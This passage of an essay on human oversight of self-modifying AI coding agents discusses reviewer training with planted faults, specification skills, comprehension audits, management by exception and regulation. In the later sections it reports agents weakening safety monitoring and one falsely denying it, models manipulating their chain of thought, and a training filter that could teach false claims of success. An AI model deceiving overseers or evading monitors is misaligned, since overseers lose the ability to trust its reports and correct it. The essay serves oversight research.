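Practice sessions can counteract the effect of rarity. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in baggage-like images, people missed a much larger share of the tools when few images contained one. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe's team found that people could still tell images with a target from images without one as well as before, but had become readier to decide that an image had no target. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback corrected this, and the correction lasted into later periods when targets were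 rare and nobody gave feedback.

A reviewer could do something similar by spending ten minutes on old changes, half of them with planted faults, before starting the day's real reviews. This would probably also lead to more false alarms, because a reviewer who is more inclined to see faults will also see some that are not there.

The airport software that adds fake weapons to baggage scans shows screeners soon afterwards whether they spotted them. Screeners also train away from the checkpoint on large collections of such images. Saskia Koller and colleagues reported in 2008 that this training made screeners better at detecting threats, including ones similar but not identical to the practice items.

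Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the automatic system fail more often, because they would stop trusting it and do its work themselves. This is a reason to tell reviewers at once when a fault was planted for practice, or to keep practice separate from real changes.

This training may still work differently for code, because a missing permission check has no shape to recognise, as a gun does. Alimena cites a 2025 study by Dan Kohen-Vacs and colleagues in which undergraduates did worse at finding and correcting errors in AI-written code than at ordinary programming tasks set by their teachers. The two kinds of task may not have been equally hard, but the result suggests that learning to write programs does not fully prepare people to check them. The evidence from visual search justifies trying planted faults in code review, and a company that does so should measure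 whether reviewers improve on faults unlike those they practised on.

### Teaching people to specify

Experienced programmers were poor at judging AI-written postconditions, so people who will read specifications instead of code will probably need training. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how long the basics take to learn. Its participants were 16 undergraduates on a course in the B-Method, in which people describe a system's possible states, the operations that change them, and the invariants that must always hold.

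The students had never used the method before. After seven weeks of lessons at three hours a week, they had two hours to turn a plain-English description of a program into a specification. The 2023 group averaged 78% and the 2024 group 73%, with individual marks from 40% to 100%. These results are encouraging, although the students had chosen an optional course and did not have to prove that their invariants held to earn the marks.

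In a second exercise of similar difficulty, students could use ChatGPT. The averages were 60% in 2023 and 71% in 2024, and students who relied on it least tended to do best. There was no comparison group, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the scores are weak evidence about current AI. In a 2025 study with Dafny by Carolina Carreira and colleagues, however, master's students did significantly better on verification exercises when they had ChatGPT, especially if they prompted it well. Both studies measured students' work with AI, so neither shows whether AI helped them learn.

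Proof assistants have a clear advantage for teaching because they check every step immediately. *Software Foundations*, a free textbook series, uses this by presenting its lessons and exercises as files for the proof assistant Rocq. In a 2022 study of first-year mathematics students, Athina Thoma and Paola Iannone found that those who had engaged with Lean, another proof assistant, used mathematical language more accurately in their written proofs and divided the proofs more clearly into steps. But these students had chosen to use Lean, so they may already have been more careful.

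Courses in AI safety engineering are newer and harder to assess. ARENA, an intensive programme in London, teaches people to train models, examine their internals and build evaluations. Its published reports rely mainly on participants' ratings of their own progress and the jobs they later get. These measures are reasonable for a career programme, but they do not show whether graduates catch more faults than other engineers.

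### Four exercises

The exercises below are illustrations. Each uses prediction or feedback, which trials support in other settings, but no trial cited here tested these exercises.

The first practises algorithms and logic. An agent proposes this code to remove people whose access to a system has expired:

```python
for name in users:
    if expired(name):
        users.remove(name)
```

In one exercise, the learner reads code that loops through a list of names and removes those whose access has expired. The list is [Ana, Ben, Cal], and Ana's and Ben's access has expired. The learner writes down which names will remain, then runs the code. Ben and Cal remain. Removing Ana moves Ben into the first position just as the loop goes on to the second, so the program never checks Ben. The learner then has to describe every list on which the code fails. It fails whenever two expired names are next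 to each other, so a test with only one expired name would not reveal the bug.

Learners can practise formal verification by trying to satisfy a specification with the worst program they can devise. Suppose the postcondition for a rollback routine requires the system's version number to match that of the last approved version. A routine that changed the number and restored no files would pass. One learner repairs the postcondition and another looks for the next flaw, such as allowing a routine to restore the files but leave the agent with its new permissions. John Wrenn and Shriram Krishnamurthi automated a related exercise in 2019. Their tool ran students' examples of correct behaviour against correct and deliberately faulty programs, and they found several benefits for an introductory course.

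Learners need only a spreadsheet to study the theory. It simulates 50 changes to an agent that passes half of all tasks, and tests each change once on 100 tasks. None of the changes has any effect, but the highest score will be about 61% on average. Learners pick the change with that score, predict its score on 100 new tasks, and then see it fall to around 50%. In the second round, one of the 50 changes raises the agent's pass rate by 5 percentage points. It will have the top score only about one time in eight, which most people find surprisingly low.

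To learn systems architecture, a team makes an isolated copy of its system and picks one service to switch off, such as the one that stores logs. Everyone writes down which jobs will stop, which will continue without recording anything, and how long an alarm will take to sound. Then they switch the service off and compare the results with their predictions. Google has disabled parts of its own systems in exercises like this since 2006. For a self-modifying agent, the team should also predict whether the gate will keep accepting changes while the logs are missing.

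### Will these skills become obsolete?

One student in the web-game experiment asked why they should learn all this if an AI could build it. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which spells out individual machine instructions. After compilers took over that work, most programmers never learned to check a compiler's output, yet they built far larger systems than before. Perhaps programmers will likewise be able to do without reading code.

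The usual reply is that a compiler translates a program whose meaning is mostly settled by the rules of the language, so anyone can use those rules to show that the compiler made a mistake. A coding agent usually starts from a request that leaves a lot open. Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete inactive accounts, and the agent deletes every account that nobody has logged into for 90 days. One of them ran the nightly backup, which never needed a login. The request didn't define "inactive", so the agent had to guess what it meant, and it carried out a wrong interpretation perfectly.

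This reply is good but limited. A better agent would check what each account was for, or ask, and it can read more of a company's records than any employee. Agents will probably need less and less help with such guesses. But someone still has to answer their questions and notice when an agent should have asked and didn't. That requires knowing what the accounts are for, much more than knowing the command that deletes them.

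The objection holds for some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. Balepur's agent users often forgot which functions a file contained, but this is also a minor loss when a search takes a second. The ability to predict the effects of a change or recognise weak evidence is harder to replace, because overseers need it to judge the agent's account of its work.

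Assembly language also never disappeared. Compiler writers and security researchers still read it, and a small number of them can serve everyone who shares a compiler. A company whose agents rewrite their own harness has no such outside experts. Keeping a few people in practice would waste some salaries if the skill proved unnecessary, but if the company keeps nobody in practice and later needs the skill, Bainbridge's argument suggests that it cannot train replacements quickly, since they would have to learn on a system that nobody at the company still understands.

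### What a better study would measure

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence is still limited. Controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale. Companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people, but don't show what those people could do without AI. The paper argues that existing measurements could not show whether AI is eroding learning at scale, and it does not claim that this is happening.

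Most of the programming experiments lasted only hours or days, and the longest lasted weeks. They mostly tested what people could remember, explain or write. A study of oversight should follow professionals for at least a year and test whether they catch bad changes to systems they are responsible for. It should also record how many good changes they reject, how long they take, and whether they can stop and restore a system that has failed.

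A large company could run such a trial by randomly assigning half of its participating developers to an hour of planted-fault practice each week, then giving everyone the same set of changes to review a year later, some with new kinds of fault. Suppose untrained developers catch 50% of the faults and trained ones catch 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about 390 attempts to catch a fault, or 39 developers with ten faults each, if the attempts were independent. One person's attempts tend to resemble one another, so about twice as many developers would be safer. Formal tests of whether staff understand the changes they approve could supply some of the same measurements.

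## Must overseers show that they understand?

An AI company could test whether the people who approve its agents' changes understand those changes, and halt the work when they don't. Some researchers want to make this a condition of continuing development. Some developers of coding agents think nobody needs to follow the details, as long as people set the direction and AI systems report problems. Others would organise AI research around cooperation between people and AI, or forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human approval.

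Part of the disagreement is about what there is to understand. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that how much understanding is enough depends on who has it, what it covers and what it is for. Someone who approves a payroll page needs to know much less than someone who approves a change to how a model trains its successor.

### A minimum that people must keep

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the name Cognitive Integrity Threshold to the least understanding with which a person can still oversee an AI's work. The threshold varies with the field, the role and the system, but it always involves three abilities:

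- Verification: trying to prove the AI's output wrong, instead of asking whether it sounds right.
- Reconstruction: working out the reasoning again under time pressure, without the AI's summary.
- Boundary awareness: recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping the work.

Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Software developers can forget syntax and still meet the threshold if they know what must always hold in the program, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way. For example, Lin and colleagues would test them by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. The tests exclude AI help because they measure what people can do when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

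Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because the AI makes up for what people don't know until something unusual happens and they have to work out which assumption failed. This is plausible, but they don't measure where the threshold lies. The experiments on programmers' comprehension found differences of degree, so a company would have to choose a pass mark and justify it.

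If an overseer can't meet the threshold, the company can redesign the work, narrow the overseer's role or give the responsibility to someone who can. Lin and colleagues object to blaming people for systems they had no real means of controlling.

### How a comprehension audit works

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a procedure that could stop development. Outside auditors would spend months inside an AI company, following its code changes, experiments and releases. A comprehension audit then has six steps:

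1. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe. It may include hundreds of code changes and agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it.
2. They study the code, data and records without telling the team. Once they announce the audit, the team has too little time to cram.
3. They question the team for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers. Team members must say if they learned something only after approving the work.
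4. They give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. Different people may answer different questions, but somebody has to be able to answer on every important aspect.
5. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has repaired the gap and the auditors have confirmed it.
6. Repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, cost the unit its permission to release anything. The company also rolls back affected releases and adds safeguards.

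How much the team must understand depends on the subject. It needs a thorough understanding of the design, of how the code behaves and of the process that led to it, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows, so the team can meet this requirement even if no one fully understands large AI models.

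A team can appeal a pause to a review board, but the pause stays in place during the appeal. The company is not allowed to punish individuals for a poor result, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know. If an expert on an important system leaves, colleagues who keep building on it have about two months to learn it.

### An imagined audit of a training recipe

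Suppose an agent proposes a filter for post-training data that removes every example a grading model scores below a set level. Three researchers approve the filter, the model's coding score rises by 5 points, and the company plans to use the recipe for its next release. The auditors choose this contribution and ask four questions:

| Question | Team's answer | Depth required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
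| Why not remove a fixed share of each dataset? | That removed good examples from the best datasets | Thorough | Adequate |
| Which examples does the filter remove? | Weak answers of every kind, about 30% in all | Thorough | Wrong |
| Could the 5-point gain be chance? | Three runs of each recipe gave gains of 4 to 6 points | Familiarity | Adequate |
| Why did mathematics scores rise too? | Nobody knows | Limited | Not held against the team |

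While preparing, the auditors had found that the filter removed 30% of all examples but 85% of those in which the model admits that it couldn't finish a task. This happened because the grading model treats an unfinished task as a bad answer. A model trained on the remaining examples might learn to claim success on tasks it didn't finish. The team should have known what the training data contained, even if it could be excused for not knowing why training has such effects.

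The team fails, and the company holds back every model trained with the recipe. The researchers examine the removed examples, decide whether to restore them, and answer further questions before the hold ends.

If they had known about the missing admissions, they could have passed even if they wrongly judged them harmless. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate comprehension from good judgment. In one of their invented examples, an engineer can't justify discarding an odd test result but passes because the engineer knows what happened and what remains unexplained.

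### Steering by intent

Boris Cherny of Anthropic describes a very different aim in *Steps of AI Adoption*, a July 2026 document that Bodkin and colleagues quote. At its fourth step, AI agents start most of the other agents, hundreds or thousands run at once, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at the third step and "pushing toward 4". Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* calls this arrangement "management by exception", meaning that people mostly step in when something goes wrong.

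The main argument for limiting human review is that people can't read code as fast as agents write it. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organising software development around agents, recommends several layers of AI review and reserves human review for regulated and critical code. At each approval point, people concentrate on what the agent has flagged.

Under the guide, engineers still have to think hard before the agent starts. They ask what the plan could break and which step is riskiest, and they revise the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry it out. That should prepare them for an auditor's questions about design, but it would help less with questions about what the finished code does in unusual cases.

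InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. By itself, this claim is compatible with comprehension audits, which let a team divide the knowledge among its members. The disagreement is over whether a program may have important parts that no person understands.

A second argument is that human approval is often a weak safeguard. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, Cherny said that having another Claude approve an agent's actions had proved safer in tests than relying on tired people. This is plausible, since 64% of users in the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues often approved some type of action without close review. But the summary gives no figures. The claim also concerns permission for single actions, such as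 running a command, and an action can be safe to permit but still be part of a bad change.

Some OpenAI staff describe their reliance on AI as a necessity. The researcher known as roon wrote that people have "really no choice but to ask another astra" (Astra is OpenAI's model) to read what the first one produced. Daniel Selsam warned that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. An Anthropic employee quoted by Bodkin and colleagues admitted that "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

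### When an AI reports the exceptions

Management by exception saves a lot of work, but people see only the reported exceptions. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, and an AI monitor flags 90 of the faulty changes and 198 of the sound ones. People then have to examine 288 changes instead of 10,000.

The other 10 faulty changes are among the 9,712 that nobody examines. Someone would have to check about 2,500 of those at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Planting known faults takes less work as a way to estimate how many the monitor misses, but it works only for the kinds of fault that people think to plant.

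The monitor may also stop working as expected. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of them had falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. Anyone relying on that agent's account would have seen no problem to investigate.

One way to catch such an agent is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". Fortune (2026) explains that newer models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without it.

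Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that keeping a person in the loop helps only "if the human can independently see into the loop". Management by exception is therefore safest for faults that show up somewhere the agents don't control, such as a failed attempt to restore a backup. To catch other faults, people need to inspect some changes that no AI has flagged, and to know the system well enough to choose those changes sensibly.

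### Can audits keep pace?

Comprehension audits also leave most changes unexamined. If people fail to understand a share $f$ of contributions, and auditors pick $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A 99% chance takes 17 audits when $f = 0.25$ and 90 when $f = 0.05$. The total number of contributions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. A company whose agents double their output therefore doesn't need twice as many audits to learn whether its staff have lost track of the work.

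Random audits are not enough to stop every poorly understood change. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in three months and nobody understands 100 of them, 22 random audits will find about two of the 100 on average. The other 98 or so will go ahead unless the auditors use warning signs to choose which contributions to check. In a self-modifying agent, one of these changes could weaken the gate that every later change must pass. An overseer who wants protection against a single dangerous change has to require an audit of every contribution that touches the gate, the permissions or the monitoring.

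Audits could also influence how staff handle the contributions that nobody audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. If any contribution might be audited, staff have a reason to understand all of them. A trial with 22 audits would take about 150 hours of the company's staff time, excluding setup, but staff might spend far more time than that studying changes they would otherwise have approved with little scrutiny.

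The auditors need to know as much as the researchers they question, and few people do. Auditors whose employer depends on the AI company for fees or access also have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company can't choose its auditor.

### Can people pass and still miss faults?

Someone could explain a change well and still overlook what is wrong with it. The experiments on AI-written postconditions do not establish whether requiring people to explain their reasoning makes them better at spotting errors.

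Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the verifiability of a coding agent's work as how often people judge it correctly. An audit could use this measure by asking the team to judge several altered versions of its own change, some harmless and some faulty. This would show whether people can use what they know. Chan and colleagues propose a related test, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage the company's research and sees whether its oversight catches the attempt.

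Some good reviewers might also fail an audit because they are nervous or speak the auditors' language poorly. Under the proposal, auditors should allow for this and repeat answers back to check that they understood them.

Nobody had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal. They suggest a trial of about three months, without binding consequences, in which two auditors grade each meeting separately. The target is agreement on at least 90% of the ratings. The trial could show what audits cost and whether auditors agree. But if it found few gaps, it couldn't show whether the team understood its work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. Including planted faults would help tell these apart.

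### Keeping people inside the research

People may find it easier to understand research they helped to do. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose building AI systems specifically to do research with people, from choosing a problem to analysing the results. They call this co-improvement because the people are supposed to become more capable too. Developers would need new benchmarks for how well an AI collaborates, and would train models to do better on them, much as they have for coding.

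Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to be faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself. They think it would be faster because people and AI are good at different things and AI isn't yet ready to do the research alone. They think it would be safer because people could redirect the work at every step, whereas an AI working by itself might pursue a badly stated goal.

Later evidence has weakened the claim about speed more than the claim about safety. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment on training strong models with weak labels, agents did far better than two researchers had, and in less time. The experiment covered one problem with an automatic score, so it doesn't show that people slow down research in general. But a company that believes they do will have a commercial reason to remove them. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas.

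Taking part doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a person can suggest ideas without learning how the agent carried them out. The software designer Geoffrey Litt argues that people need to understand the code well enough to keep contributing, which Willison summarises as "Understand to participate". This gives them a practical reason to learn, beyond satisfying an auditor. Agents could make learning easier, for instance by making shorter changes. Wang and colleagues found that agents' fixes on a standard benchmark were consistently longer than the reference solutions.

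### Requiring approval, or forbidding the loop

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing. It called for a rule against AI systems copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues want to uphold this rule until someone makes a strong case that self-improvement without human oversight is safe.

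A rule that requires only approval would be easy to satisfy, because a person can click to approve a thousand changes without understanding them. The word "assistance" implies more than approval, but the sentence doesn't specify how much more. Comprehension audits are one way to make the requirement specific.

Some American politicians want to go further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. According to *Reason* magazine, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Neither proposal is law. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested limiting the computing power used to research new capabilities and requiring companies to wait before using a new model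 for AI research.

If people can't understand an AI's changes, the main advantage of a ban is that it wouldn't require them to. But it is hard to define which changes to ban. A broad ban could cover much ordinary programming, while a narrow one might miss changes such as AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routines. One researcher in a 2026 survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. Still, 14 of the 25 researchers surveyed considered automated AI research a serious or primary risk.

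These positions differ most over what to do when an AI makes a useful change that nobody can understand. Bodkin and colleagues would hold it back until somebody can. Under management by exception, it could go ahead if the AI reviewers found nothing wrong. A company could let such changes go ahead when it can easily reverse them, and hold back any that affect its ability to reverse changes.

### What the rules require

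The European Union's AI Act has three articles on the competence of people who work with AI. Article 4, as it took effect in February 2025, required companies to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such measures. Neither version requires anyone to test what staff have learned.

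Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, *The National Law Review* reported in July.

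These articles would rarely apply to an agent that rewrites its own harness inside an AI company. Most such agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, and the Act generally exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market.

In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters. The agreement carries out a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could confirm that a company has a review procedure without asking a reviewer to explain a change, so whether audits test understanding depends on what the standards require auditors to examine. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's,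 but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

### Reactor operators and conference papers

People in other fields already have to demonstrate what they know. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining it. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video takes little enough effort to require for every paper, but an author can rehearse it, and nobody can interrupt with a question. In Bodkin and colleagues' other invented example, a team describes its software correctly until an auditor asks a follow-up question and then asks to see the code.

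The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires far more of people who run reactors. They must pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes handling faults on a control-room simulator. A licence lasts six years, but operators take another operating test every year and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licence active. Operators must therefore show that they can act on their knowledge, and they must also keep practising, as Bainbridge recommended.

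An AI company's software may change thousands of times between two annual tests, whereas a reactor changes slowly and follows well-understood physics. A licence could therefore cover lasting skills, such as diagnosing a planted fault or restoring an earlier version, but not knowledge of last week's changes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes experts in a subject from people trained to detect AI failures. Licensing suits failure detection because it is a general skill. A comprehension audit can test what a team knows about its own system.
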